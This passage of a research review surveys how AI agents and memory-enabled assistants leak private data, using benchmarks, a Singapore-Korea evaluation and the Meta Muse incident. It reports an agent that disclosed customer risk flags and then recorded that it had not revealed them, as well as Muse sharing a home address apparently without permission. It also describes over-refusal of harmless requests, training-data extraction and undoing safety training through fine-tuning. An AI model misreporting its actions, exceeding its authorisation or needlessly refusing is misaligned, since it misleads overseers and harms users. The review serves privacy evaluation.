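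Both studies therefore put official numbers near the bottom, but Liu and colleagues found rates near zero, while Guo and colleagues found 29.4 percent for Social Security numbers. The discussions gave an agent no work-related reason to repeat a number from the private document, whereas the office tasks had agents copy and summarise files that contained one. The scoring may also have contributed to the order that Liu and colleagues report. They counted an item as leaked if its value appeared in the attacker's message or if another model could reliably infer it from that message, and a country or a year is much easier to mention by chance or to infer than a card number. The breakdown by type covers only one model, released in 2024, so it is modest support for the order and poor evidence about the rates of current agents.

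In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) sorted protected facts by their relation to the task instead of by type. Their 265 scenarios are workplace decisions with fixed rules, such as who should take on a piece of work or whether a hospital should discharge a patient. Each scenario contains facts the decision requires and facts that should not influence it. Some facts in the second group are personal and irrelevant to the decision. Others are private details attached to a necessary fact. For example, a scheduler needs to know that a colleague is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment. The scenarios also include distractors, which look relevant but don't count under the rules.

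A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, with a strong instruction to protect privacy, produced these rates:

| Relation to the task | Share of facts wrongly included |
|---|---|
| Unrelated personal fact | 0.2% |
| Private detail attached to a necessary fact | 35.7% |
| Distractor that looks relevant | 42.9% |

The researchers conclude that relevance to the task is the main driver of violations. The rates measure what the agent put into the summary it used to make its decision, which is an earlier stage than an email to an outsider. They also count a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. Both choices apply to all the rows, so they can't account for a difference as large as that between 0.2 and 35.7 percent. Human annotators agreed with 86.5 percent of the labels that separate appropriate from inappropriate facts, so the labels on some distractors may be debatable.

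This result suggests another explanation for the leakage rates of preferences and card numbers. Preferences and bookings often concern the trip or meeting an agent is writing about, while card numbers seldom do. Gupta and colleagues did not compare sensitive and trivial facts that were equally relevant, so they can't show that sensitivity has no effect. But their result means that a low leakage rate for card numbers in summaries and status reports is weak evidence that agents would withhold them in a task such as handling a disputed payment, where the card number would look useful.

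They also divided the data among several agents, one for each team member. Across eight models, an average of 36.8 percent of the inappropriate facts leaked with a single agent, 26.4 percent when the agents communicated through a coordinator, and 19.0 percent when they contacted one another directly. Single agents gathered more than 90 percent of the facts the decisions required, while agents that contacted one another directly gathered between 45 and 69 percent, so part of the reduction in leaks came from sharing less of everything.

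### Correct work with unsafe handling

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a June 2026 report by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The evaluation used 12 tasks closer to real jobs, in areas such as customer service, staff onboarding and software maintenance. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models. For each task, they wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some covered whether the agent had done the job correctly, and others whether it had handled the data safely, for example whether an email contained an access key.

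Agents met at least 80 percent of the safety criteria in every set of results, but the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0 to 58.3 percent, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In one task, a customer pressed for the name and prices of a shop's supplier, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models did the job correctly every time but were never fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion.

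The institutes reviewed a tenth of the runs by hand and then searched others for unusual behaviour. They found that agents were usually careful with obvious secrets such as passwords and access keys. The disclosures they describe include the following:

| Item | Who received it | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier details | Customer | The customer kept asking |
| Customer's personal access token | Colleague in the same company | Email passing a technical problem to an engineer |
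| Customer information | The public | Summary or help page based on internal records |
| Internal risk flags | The customer they described | Refund request that needed a supervisor |

Supplier details are business secrets, not personal data, but the other three items all concern a customer. The access token is the most informative exception to agents' usual caution because it works much like a password. The agent sent it to an engineer who was legitimately helping to solve the problem, and nothing in the situation looked like theft. The engineer needed a description of the fault, and a placeholder could have replaced the token.

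Two of the Korean tasks involved many credentials. In one, the agent had to turn a security review into reports that outsiders could read. In the other, it had to copy software settings from a private code repository to a public one, and the settings contained access tokens, login keys and internal server addresses. In Korea's runs of the security review, agents met at least 97 percent of the correctness criteria, but only 10 percent of runs were fully safe. In the copying task, between 0 and 10 percent of runs were fully safe. These scores cover whole tasks, and a run could fail because the agent exposed a server address or gathered too much information, so they don't measure how often the credentials themselves leaked. However, the presence of credentials in a file clearly doesn't ensure that an agent will handle the whole file safely.

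Some failures were unrelated to whether agents recognised sensitive data. In the onboarding task, agents sometimes guessed a recipient's email address instead of looking it up, and they got the domain wrong at least eight times. An email sent to the wrong domain could reach a stranger, regardless of how sensitive its contents were.

Other runs looked safe because the agent had done too little. One agent, asked to summarise reports of software faults, read only their titles and never opened the text that held the sensitive data. The model acting as judge rated this as an effective protective measure, but the human reviewer said the agent's ability to remove sensitive data had not been tested. The reviewer's view is consistent with the institutes' rules. Under these rules, a safety criterion is marked "not applicable" and left out of the safety score if the agent never took the step at which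 a leak could happen.

The two test systems also gave different results for the same models and tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, the model with the best safety scores was both fully correct and fully safe in 58.3 percent of Singapore's runs and 35.0 percent of Korea's. Its safety hardly differed between the two, so most of the gap came from how often it completed the tasks correctly. A combined score can therefore make an agent look worse at protecting data when it has only completed fewer tasks correctly.

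### Models' answers about privacy and their behaviour

Asking a model whether a disclosure is appropriate is a poor substitute for testing it in a simulated workplace, though it is easier, as the older ConfAIde results already suggested. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web-browsing agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share and review code. It counted a leak whenever an agent used sensitive information that the task did not require. In one example, an agent had to approve a code change on the basis of a conversation in which a colleague also mentioned her coming absence. The agent approved the change and wrote about the absence in its public comment.

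Most of the agents, which ran models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families of the time, leaked information in 12 to 46 percent of tasks. When the researchers asked models directly whether it was appropriate to disclose the information, the answers overstated how well the agents protected it. This is probably because the question draws attention to privacy, whereas an agent writing a comment about code has to notice the problem unprompted.

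PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Shao and others published in 2024, allows a closer comparison because it uses the same cases for both kinds of test. It turns a privacy norm into a short story and then into a simulated record of an agent's work. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the benchmark includes questions about privacy and a single action for the model to take. An evaluator can therefore see whether a model makes a disclosure after answering that it would be wrong. The simulation is text only, so it does not fully reproduce the conditions of a working agent with several applications open.

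In the refund task of the Singapore and Korea evaluation, an agent broke a disclosure rule it had stated earlier in the same run. The shop's records showed that the customer had a "critical" risk level and was on a watchlist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that company policy forbade it to reveal internal notes or risk flags to the customer. A few turns later, it sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist entry and the concerns about earlier refunds. It then recorded that it had informed the customer without revealing the flags. An evaluator who had asked the agent about the policy or relied on its account of the conversation would have found nothing wrong. Baek and colleagues recommend judging a run by what the agent actually sent.

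### The Muse incident

Muse, a Meta agent that carries out everyday tasks for its users, leaked a user's home address within days of its launch. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that the Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, told him that Robb was there.

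It is less clear what Robb had authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, reports that Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but that he says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. Sood wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that Meta was investigating, and that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorisation it already had. One incident can't show how often this happens, and no outsider has a full record of Muse's context.

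Under contextual integrity, a buyer who is coming to collect a keyboard is a proper recipient of the seller's address, provided the seller has agreed to that particular sale and visit. By Robb's account, Muse did not have his agreement. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says Muse is designed to ask for approval before more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. Meta's executives feared that people who had to approve every small step would start to approve requests without thinking. This protection depends on how the agent classifies each action. If it treats sending the address as part of a listing the user has already approved, it won't ask, even though a stranger will then come to the user's home.

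## Testing what models disclose from stored memories of a user

An assistant can disclose a fact that its user mentioned weeks earlier, even if the fact appears in none of the files it opened for the task. Researchers test for this by giving a model a list of facts about a user and a task that needs only a few of them. Agents doing office work leaked preferences far more often than card numbers. In memory tests, models also protect official numbers fairly well, but there are signs that they leak health facts more readily than less sensitive ones.

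### How assistants store and reuse facts

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) divides an assistant's memory of a user into persistent memory, a separate store of facts about the user, and chat history, the record of earlier conversations. Assistants save facts to persistent memory either at the user's request or unprompted. The paper cites a study of ChatGPT in which users had not asked for 96 percent of the stored entries, and 28 percent of the entries contained personal information.

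The assistant's software saves each fact about the user as a short sentence and copies the sentences into the model's context when a new conversation starts. Some systems select only the memories that resemble the user's request, but many current assistants insert the whole list, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. The model then has to work out which facts belong in its answer.

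Models often connect a memory to a request through a shared word or theme. In one of Pulipaka and colleagues' test cases, a user asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The stored memories included a near-drowning and a fear of deep water, and models warned the user about the phobia. In another case, the user's friend had said he needed some space. A former partner had used the same words to end a relationship with the user, and that memory influenced the models' advice about the friend.

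### How CIMemories works

A test of what a model discloses from stored memories needs a profile of the user, a task with a recipient, and a label marking each fact in the profile as needed or not needed for the task. Under contextual integrity, each label applies only to that fact in that task.

For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built profiles of ten invented people. They chose three life events for each person, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. A language model then wrote up to seven facts about each event in each of nine domains: education, employment, finance, health, housing, legal matters, mental health, relationships and schedules. The profiles contain 147 facts on average. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan, and kept about 46 for each profile.

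GPT-5 labelled each fact as one to share or one to withhold for a given task. It judged every combination of fact and task ten times in each of the three privacy roles that Guo and colleagues also used. A fact received a label only if all 30 judgements agreed. The average task has 6.7 facts to share and 83.7 to withhold. The test ignores the remaining 56 or so, which are debatable.

The model under test receives the whole list of memories and writes a message to the recipient. A judge model then checks which facts the message contains. The judge counts a fact only if the message states the entire value, so it misses hints and partial disclosures. The prompt follows the wording of OpenAI's memory feature and includes an instruction to consider the memories when writing. This instruction encourages leaks, though real products may encourage them in the same way.

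The researchers report two rates. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the message includes. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, over five answers to every task. An average fact has about 130 chances to leak (26 tasks with five answers each), so the violation rate is much stricter than the attribute leakage rates for agents and can't be compared with them.

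### Violations in CIMemories

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate partly because it shared little information of any kind. But models that leaked more were not reliably more useful. Mistral 7B, for example, leaked more than twice as many facts as GPT-5 but included fewer of the necessary facts. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

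Violations accumulate with use. With one answer per task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. With five answers per task, the figure rose to 25.1 percent. If every fact had the same 9.6 percent chance of leaking in each round of answers, independently of the other rounds, five rounds would have exposed

1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

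Some facts must therefore leak repeatedly, but each new round also exposed facts that had not leaked before. A user who asks for a new draft of a letter may get one that reveals different private details.

GPT-5's violation rate also rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same, when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more private facts to the profiles and kept the number of necessary facts constant.

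### Violations by type of fact

The published breakdown by domain covers GPT-5 on 13 example tasks. The table below averages those figures, giving each task equal weight. The last column leaves out the six tasks addressed to health services, counsellors and support groups.

| Domain | All 13 tasks | Seven other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Employment | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Schedules | 5.2% | 6.6% |
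| Relationships | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Finance | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Legal matters | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Housing | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Mental health | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Education | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Health facts leaked most overall, but mainly in messages about health. An emergency room received 25.0 percent of the health facts it did not need. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, meaning that the model finds the right domain but can't separate the necessary details from the rest. Financial facts leaked in the same way. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3 percent of those it did not need.

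Outside health settings, facts about work and schedules leaked more than health facts, but thirteen examples are too few to establish a ranking. Mental health facts, which most people would consider at least as sensitive as physical health facts, rarely leaked. Some leaks were still serious. Messages by GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B disclosed a change in blood pressure medication to a financial aid office, a weight loss to a loan officer, and a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator.

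### Health memories in PersistBench

PersistBench, first published in February 2026, appears to show models bringing health facts into unrelated work. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 requests, each with a short list of memories from several areas of life. A model failed a request if a judge model found that an irrelevant memory had clearly damaged at least one of three answers. The median failure rate was 53 percent, and rates ranged from 4.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91.0 percent for a version of Qwen3.

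The researchers write that medical and health memories leaked most, including into professional tasks. Family and relationship memories also leaked often, and financial memories slightly less often. This would reverse the pattern in the agent tests, at least for health, but the evidence is thin. The researchers give no rates for the ranking, and their highest published rate, 61 percent, is for memories of "educational and formative experiences" in requests about health, so it doesn't measure leaks of health memories.

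The way the test cases were built may also have favoured health memories. A language model repeatedly reworked the memories and requests to make other models fail, and its instructions recommended vivid details and emotional triggers, which are easier to write about an illness than about a salary. The judge was also strict. A person who checked 52 of its decisions agreed with 68 percent of the failures it had flagged.

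Most of these failures are not leaks in the ordinary sense, because the model replies to the user whose memories it has stored. An unwanted mention of the user's illness in advice about a presentation is awkward, but a similar mention in an email drafted for colleagues becomes a leak if the user sends the email without reading it.

### What commercial assistants store and disclose

Jarin and colleagues audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026 and published the results in November. They invented two users with 83 personal facts in 11 categories and revealed the facts to each assistant in ordinary conversations, without asking it to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history and checked what remained in persistent memory. ChatGPT had stored 80.7 percent of the facts and Claude 31.3 percent. Questions about individual facts revealed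 an average of 21.2 percentage points more of the facts than the lists of memories that users can inspect.

In a second version, the invented users pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this". The table shows how often the assistants acknowledged saving a fact, averaged over the five products:

| Category | Saved |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and card numbers | 30.0% |
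| Harmful behaviour, such as drug use | 48.2% |
| Health | 53.1% |
| Finance | 60.9% |
| Personal history | 62.2% |
| Difficult events, such as divorce | 62.3% |
| Life events, such as graduation | 63.3% |
| Location | 64.5% |
| Demographics | 65.8% |
| Preferences | 66.7% |
| Family and relationships | 69.1% |

This order roughly follows public ratings of sensitivity, but only the average for identifiers is far from the others. The averages also combine products with very different results. ChatGPT acknowledged saving 80.3 percent of the health facts, while Claude acknowledged saving 3.0 percent.

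The assistants showed a similar pattern when the researchers tried to retrieve the facts. They explicitly refused, citing privacy, safety or policy, in 31.3 percent of attempts to obtain identifiers, the highest rate for any category, and in 4.8 percent of attempts to obtain preferences. With all memory switched on, the assistants did not disclose the requested fact in 69.5 percent of attempts overall, often without giving such a reason. These attempts came from the user's own account, so an answer would leak information only if somebody else was using the account.

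One part of the audit tested disclosure to an outsider. Gemini was the only assistant that would send emails by itself, and the researchers used adversarial prompts to test whether its emails would include stored facts that the current conversation had not mentioned. The leakage rate was 31.9 percent overall and about 10 percent for identifiers. The leaked facts included an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, severe anaemia and heavy drinking. Gemini's tendency not to save identifiers can explain only part of the gap, because chat history was switched on and the conversations containing the identifiers were still in the account.

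Deleting memories did not always stop the products from disclosing them. The researchers deleted everything the products' controls allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. For facts the users had mentioned in ordinary conversation, ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7 percent of answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8 percent and Claude in 0.6 percent. Across the products, life events were still disclosed most often, at 20.0 percent.

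### Facts that become inferable without being stated

Memory can also reveal facts that the user never stated. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, October 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, income, disability and citizenship, taken from an American census survey. Each user held 80 conversations with an assistant, whose model summarised every conversation for the record. The assistant could read the earlier summaries in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The model then guessed all 24 attributes from the full record.

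Across four models, the share of correct guesses averaged 53.3 percent without memory and 59.3 percent with it. Many attributes have only a few possible values, so a model will get some right by guessing the most common one, which makes the difference between the results with and without memory more informative than either result alone.

The difference comes from what users say after the assistant has used its memory. For example, a user might mention that her shifts keep changing. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that assumes she works shifts. She accepts it and adds a detail about her job, which goes into the next summary. With memory, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5 percent of their later messages in a conversation, compared with 12.1 percent without memory.

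Kaneko and colleagues also blocked every message in which a user stated or confirmed one of the attributes. On average, the four models could still infer 53.5 percent of the attributes with memory and 48.0 percent without it. They could do this from cues alone, especially when the assistant built on the cues and the user did not object.

Refusing to discuss a subject could itself reveal personal information. Users refused more often when their answer was sensitive, such as having no health insurance, and the model then guessed that answer more often. As a result, it guessed correctly more often for uninsured users and less often for insured ones, because it wrongly guessed that more of them were uninsured. These two changes in accuracy differed by 33 percentage points. The equivalent difference was 30 points for people who were not citizens and 21 for people with a disability.

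The simulated users may not behave like real people, but a small pilot with eight people found an effect in the same direction. Each participant held 30 conversations, with instructions not to state any of eight attributes. For every participant, the model's first guess was correct for more attributes with memory on than with it off. For seven participants, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not recall mentioning.

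### Why health facts might leak more from memory

Health facts may leak partly because they seem relevant to personal advice. Illness affects work, travel, money and family, so a model can easily connect it to a request. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether relevance matters in general by randomly swapping memories between cases. Failure rates, which had ranged from 4.0 to 59.5 percent across models, fell to between 2.0 and 20.0 percent. Some of that fall was inevitable because they had selected the original combinations for causing failures, but it was large enough to suggest that a memory's relevance to the request matters. Gupta and colleagues' results for workplace decisions also suggest this. Neither study compared sensitive and trivial facts that were equally relevant, so the role of relevance in health leaks remains untested.

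Training may strengthen this effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can make it disclose private memories unprompted, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Another possible reason is that health memories are ordinary sentences, whereas card and identity numbers have a recognisable format and often a label. None of these studies compared the same fact in both forms. The closest test, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), grouped memories under headings such as "Health" and "Finance" and reduced PersistBench failures by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Layout therefore matters, but the study did not change the wording of the memories. Jarin and colleagues' audit offers some evidence that format is not the reason. Its invented users gave their identifiers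 in ordinary conversation, and the assistants still protected them better than other facts, although the assistants may have recognised the identifiers from their digits alone.

The absence of a direct request can't by itself explain why health facts would leak differently from other personal information. Models may disclose health facts when helping with an email because such a request doesn't look like the kind that safety training teaches them to decline. Jarin and colleagues tested part of this idea. Tasks that needed a stored health fact drew it out in 14 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for direct questions. But disclosure of preferences rose in much the same proportion, from 15 to 22 percent, so using tasks instead of questions did not affect sensitive facts in particular. In AgentCIScope, nobody requested the card numbers either, yet they leaked much less often than preferences.

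A direct test would compare facts that are equally relevant to a task and differ only in sensitivity. For example, a user might ask an assistant to write an email moving a meeting. In one version of the test, the assistant has a stored memory that she has a chemotherapy session at that time, and in the other, that she has a haircut. Either appointment would explain the conflict, but the email doesn't need to mention it.

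### Whether more sensitive data leaks less

Jarin and colleagues included official numbers in their memory tests, and their results agree with the finding from agent tests that these numbers leak less than preferences. CIMemories and PersistBench have no separate category for passwords, card numbers or identity numbers, so they can't show whether models protect this information.

Results conflict on health data. Guo and colleagues found relatively low leakage under laws on health records and under the GDPR's Article 9, which covers health data. But PersistBench ranks health memories as the most likely to leak, and Gemini put medical details in emails to an outsider. The tests differ in their recipients, tasks and scoring, and the PersistBench ranking is weak evidence. The results therefore don't establish that health data generally leaks more than less sensitive data, but they do make it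 unsafe to assume that it leaks less.

An evaluator should therefore not treat a low leakage rate for card numbers as evidence that an assistant will protect a diagnosis. Evaluators should measure two separate rates for health facts, one for messages to health services and one for messages to everyone else. In the CIMemories examples, GPT-5's average violation rate for health facts was 13.3 percent in the health and support tasks and 3.8 percent in the others. A single figure would not have shown where most of the leaks occurred.

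## Finding out why a model protects some categories more than others

Researchers usually attribute models' caution with passwords and identity numbers to safety training, but they mostly infer this from the refusals themselves and seldom test it. In the banking study, Alizadeh and colleagues call safety training only the "likely" cause. In early runs they noticed that the models became more careful when an instruction contained the word "password", so they wrote four injected instructions, three with the word and one without. But only the three with the word asked for the password, and none asked for it under another name, so the results can't show whether the models reacted to the word or recognised the danger. They also can't show whether the models would have been just as careful before safety training, because the researchers tested only finished models.

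The cause matters to anyone who relies on this caution. A model that reacts to the word "password" may disclose one that a file lists as a "login phrase". If a filter in one product is responsible, the caution will disappear when a company runs the same model without that filter. And if agents leave card numbers out of emails only because emails rarely need them, they may include the numbers when a task requires them.

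### Developers' rules on private data

Safety training starts from a developer's decision about what its models should decline. OpenAI publishes its decisions in a document called the Model Spec. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, models had to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available somewhere online. The rule adds: "Whether information is private or sensitive depends in part on context." OpenAI illustrates its rules with example requests, including these:

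| Request | Answer OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| A mayor's office phone number and email address | Give them |
| The same mayor's personal phone number | Decline |
| Contact details for estate agents in a Texas city | Give them |
| Home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details of a company's staff | Decline, and suggest another way to approach the company |
| Names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory the user has uploaded | Give them |

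A model should give out some phone numbers and withhold others, so it could not follow these rules using only a list of data types. Copying from the alumni directory is acceptable because the user already has it and copying adds little risk.

These examples would not explain why a model protected an identity number more closely than a home address, because the request about a company's staff covers both and OpenAI wants the model to withhold both. The examples are more consistent with the gap between identity numbers and preferences, since none of them concerns a preference, a booking or an account balance.

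They also mostly involve a user who wants to find out about someone else. Another rule in the October 2025 version covers private data already in a model's context. Before each tool call involving sensitive data, the model should assess how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects the tool has, and whether the user would want the information shared. A model that is unsure about the data or the tool should ask the user or avoid the call.

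Three of these four checks concern the setting, much as contextual integrity requires. But the rule applies only to tool calls "involving sensitive data", so a model must first recognize the data as sensitive. It will probably recognize a password, but if it doesn't recognize a hotel booking as sensitive, it may never check whether the recipient should have it. A model could therefore follow the rule and still show the pattern seen in the agent tests.

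OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has a section on memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The section also requires contextual integrity. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

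This wording covers a preference or a booking as well as a password, because it depends on the setting rather than the type of data. Privacy is also more prominent among the root rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI's description of these rules' purpose now emphasises "exposing private personal information". He considers this change a mistake because it gives less prominence to physical harm and to protecting the order in which models rank instructions. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. That criticism fits the pregnancy example, since few people would want a model to announce a pregnancy to colleagues. It is much harder to decide whether a hotel should learn that a guest sleeps badly.

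Guo and colleagues published their agent tests in the same month as the new version, so the results are unlikely to reflect any training on it. OpenAI also warns that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but researchers have to test the model to find out whether it complies.

Anthropic relies less on rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and, by Anthropic's account, directly shapes that behaviour. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data, which are training examples that a model writes from it. Anthropic generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", but thinks clear rules make most sense when errors have very serious consequences, when a model's own judgment may not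 be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

Sending a password to a stranger arguably meets all three conditions, and mentioning a hotel preference meets none. Training that followed this reasoning would make Claude very predictable about passwords and leave it to use its judgment about preferences. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that agents running Claude were generally better than most others at protecting passwords and official numbers. But they reported a similar finding for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained under a different document. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

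### Hazard lists, example refusals and rewards

Developers need more than a general rule to write thousands of training examples, so many use a list of hazards. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, includes privacy in its list. Meta uses a closely related list for Llama Guard, a model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The first Llama Guard, in 2023, had no privacy category. Llama Guard 3, in 2024, defined a privacy violation as an answer containing sensitive, nonpublic personal information that "could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security".

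Passwords and card numbers clearly fit this definition. A home address fits if someone might use it to find and hurt the resident. Marital status and taste in films hardly fit. A diagnosis is harder to classify, because disclosing it is more likely to cause embarrassment or discrimination than a loss of security. A developer who used this definition to choose training examples could therefore end up with many about log-ins and few about illness, although the public and the GDPR both treat health data as sensitive.

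Fine-tuning on example refusals for each hazard does not specify which feature of a request made refusal correct, so the model may learn any feature that separates the refused requests from the rest.

Suppose 1,000 training requests contain the word "password", and the model should refuse 950 of them. The other 50 come from people who are entitled to the password. A model that refuses every request containing the word would be right 95 percent of the time. To get the other 50 right, it would also have to learn who is entitled to a password. A developer could make the word useless for predicting the correct answer by using equal numbers of both kinds of request, with the same wording except for the recipient.

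Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between how well a model protects passwords and how well it protects preferences. A grader who compares two travel summaries will probably mark one down for containing a password. The same grader may prefer a summary that mentions the traveller's dislike of early flights, because it looks more complete and personal. If many graders judge this way, the model learns to omit passwords and include preferences. This explanation is plausible, but developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check it.

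Developers' own tests don't explain why a model protects some categories more than others either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with that model in August 2025, reports one score for personal data, alongside categories such as hate and self-harm, so it can't show whether the model refused requests for passwords more often than requests for addresses. Tests of this kind also measure how a model responds to improper requests, whereas the agents in Guo and colleagues' office tasks leaked data that nobody had asked for.

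### Reacting to words or judging the recipient

Requests that sound dangerous but are harmless can distinguish a model that reacts to words from one that judges who is entitled to the data, whereas both will behave alike when a stranger asks for a password. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and others published in 2023, contains 250 such harmless requests, including one about how to "kill" a computer program. Some concern privacy, such as questions about the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 requests are similar in wording but unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

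Llama 2, with the standing instructions Meta supplied at the time, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues think models overreact to particular words because those words appear mostly in dangerous requests during training. OR-Bench, a much larger test published in 2024 by Justin Cui and others, has about 80,000 requests in ten categories, including privacy. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, which suggests that they can't reliably tell the two apart.

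DecodingTrust, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Boxin Wang and others, put invented personal data into the models' context and then asked for it. Both models protected Social Security numbers better than some other types, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI had trained them on those keywords. But after seeing a few examples of an assistant disclosing personal data, both models disclosed every type. Protection also depended on differences in wording that have little to do with privacy. The models could reveal a secret they had received "confidentially" but keep one they had received "in confidence".

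These results are good evidence that models of 2023 and 2024 reacted partly to words. They are weaker evidence about current models, which have had more training on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. More recent studies also report behaviour that a simple reaction to words would not explain. In Ebead and colleagues' simulated conversation, a model played a woman applying for citizenship. She asked the supposed official to prove who he was, then gave him her Social Security number after he pressured her. A reaction to the name of the item alone would not explain the request for proof or the change after pressure. The model assessed whether the man was entitled to the number and wrongly concluded that he was.

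In the evaluation by the Singapore and Korea institutes, the agent that sent a customer's access token to an engineer may have made the opposite mistake. The engineer was a colleague with a legitimate job to do, so an agent that looked only at the recipient might have approved the email. It also had to consider whether the engineer needed the token. A model can therefore leak data even if it is good at recognising secrets or at judging recipients.

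An evaluator can look for both habits with pairs of requests. In one pair, the recipient changes. An agent is asked to send the password for a shared calendar to a new member of the team, or to a supplier. If it gives the supplier the password, it isn't judging the recipient. In another pair, the word changes but the situation stays harmless. The host of a quiz night asks an agent to tell all the guests the "password" for the door, or the "theme" of the evening. An agent that refuses to send the quiz-night password is reacting to the word.

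### Memorised data

Researchers can also study the effect of later training through data that a model memorised during pre-training, because that data stays in the weights while the model's behaviour changes. In 2023, Milad Nasr and others found a type of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. It then reproduced training data about 150 times as often as it normally did. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. They checked some of the outputs for personal data and found that 16.9 percent contained memorised personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

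Further training had therefore made ChatGPT much less likely to repeat this data but had not removed it. OpenAI blocked the original request, but in a later version of the work, published in 2025, the researchers also recovered training data by fine-tuning the model through OpenAI's service. So an outsider with no access to the weights could partly undo the training that had kept the data hidden.

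Nasr and colleagues did not isolate the effect of safety training on this result. Training a general model to be a chatbot teaches it to answer questions instead of continuing web pages, and that alone would reduce the repetition of memorised text. The result is also weak evidence about which types of data a model protects, because the types that appeared depended on what the web pages contained. A phone number at the foot of a company's web page may occur thousands of times in the training data, while a private password may occur once or not at all.

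Memorised data could still help to separate the explanations. Researchers could train a small model on documents about invented people, with each person's password, address and favourite food appearing equally often, so that frequency couldn't explain any difference in protection. They could then check how readily the model repeats each item before and after safety training. If all three were equally easy to obtain before and only the password became harder to obtain afterwards, safety training would be the cause of the password's extra protection. This would not show how a model treats data in its context, which it doesn't need to remember.

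### Harmless training that damages privacy

*Privacy Collapse*, published in January 2026, comes closest to a controlled experiment on how training affects a model's handling of private data in its context. The researchers created 3,000 requests of the kind a personal assistant receives, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and gave each one two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asks the user's permission before looking in places such as emails and files, while in the other it chooses what to read and use without asking. Neither set contains a privacy violation.

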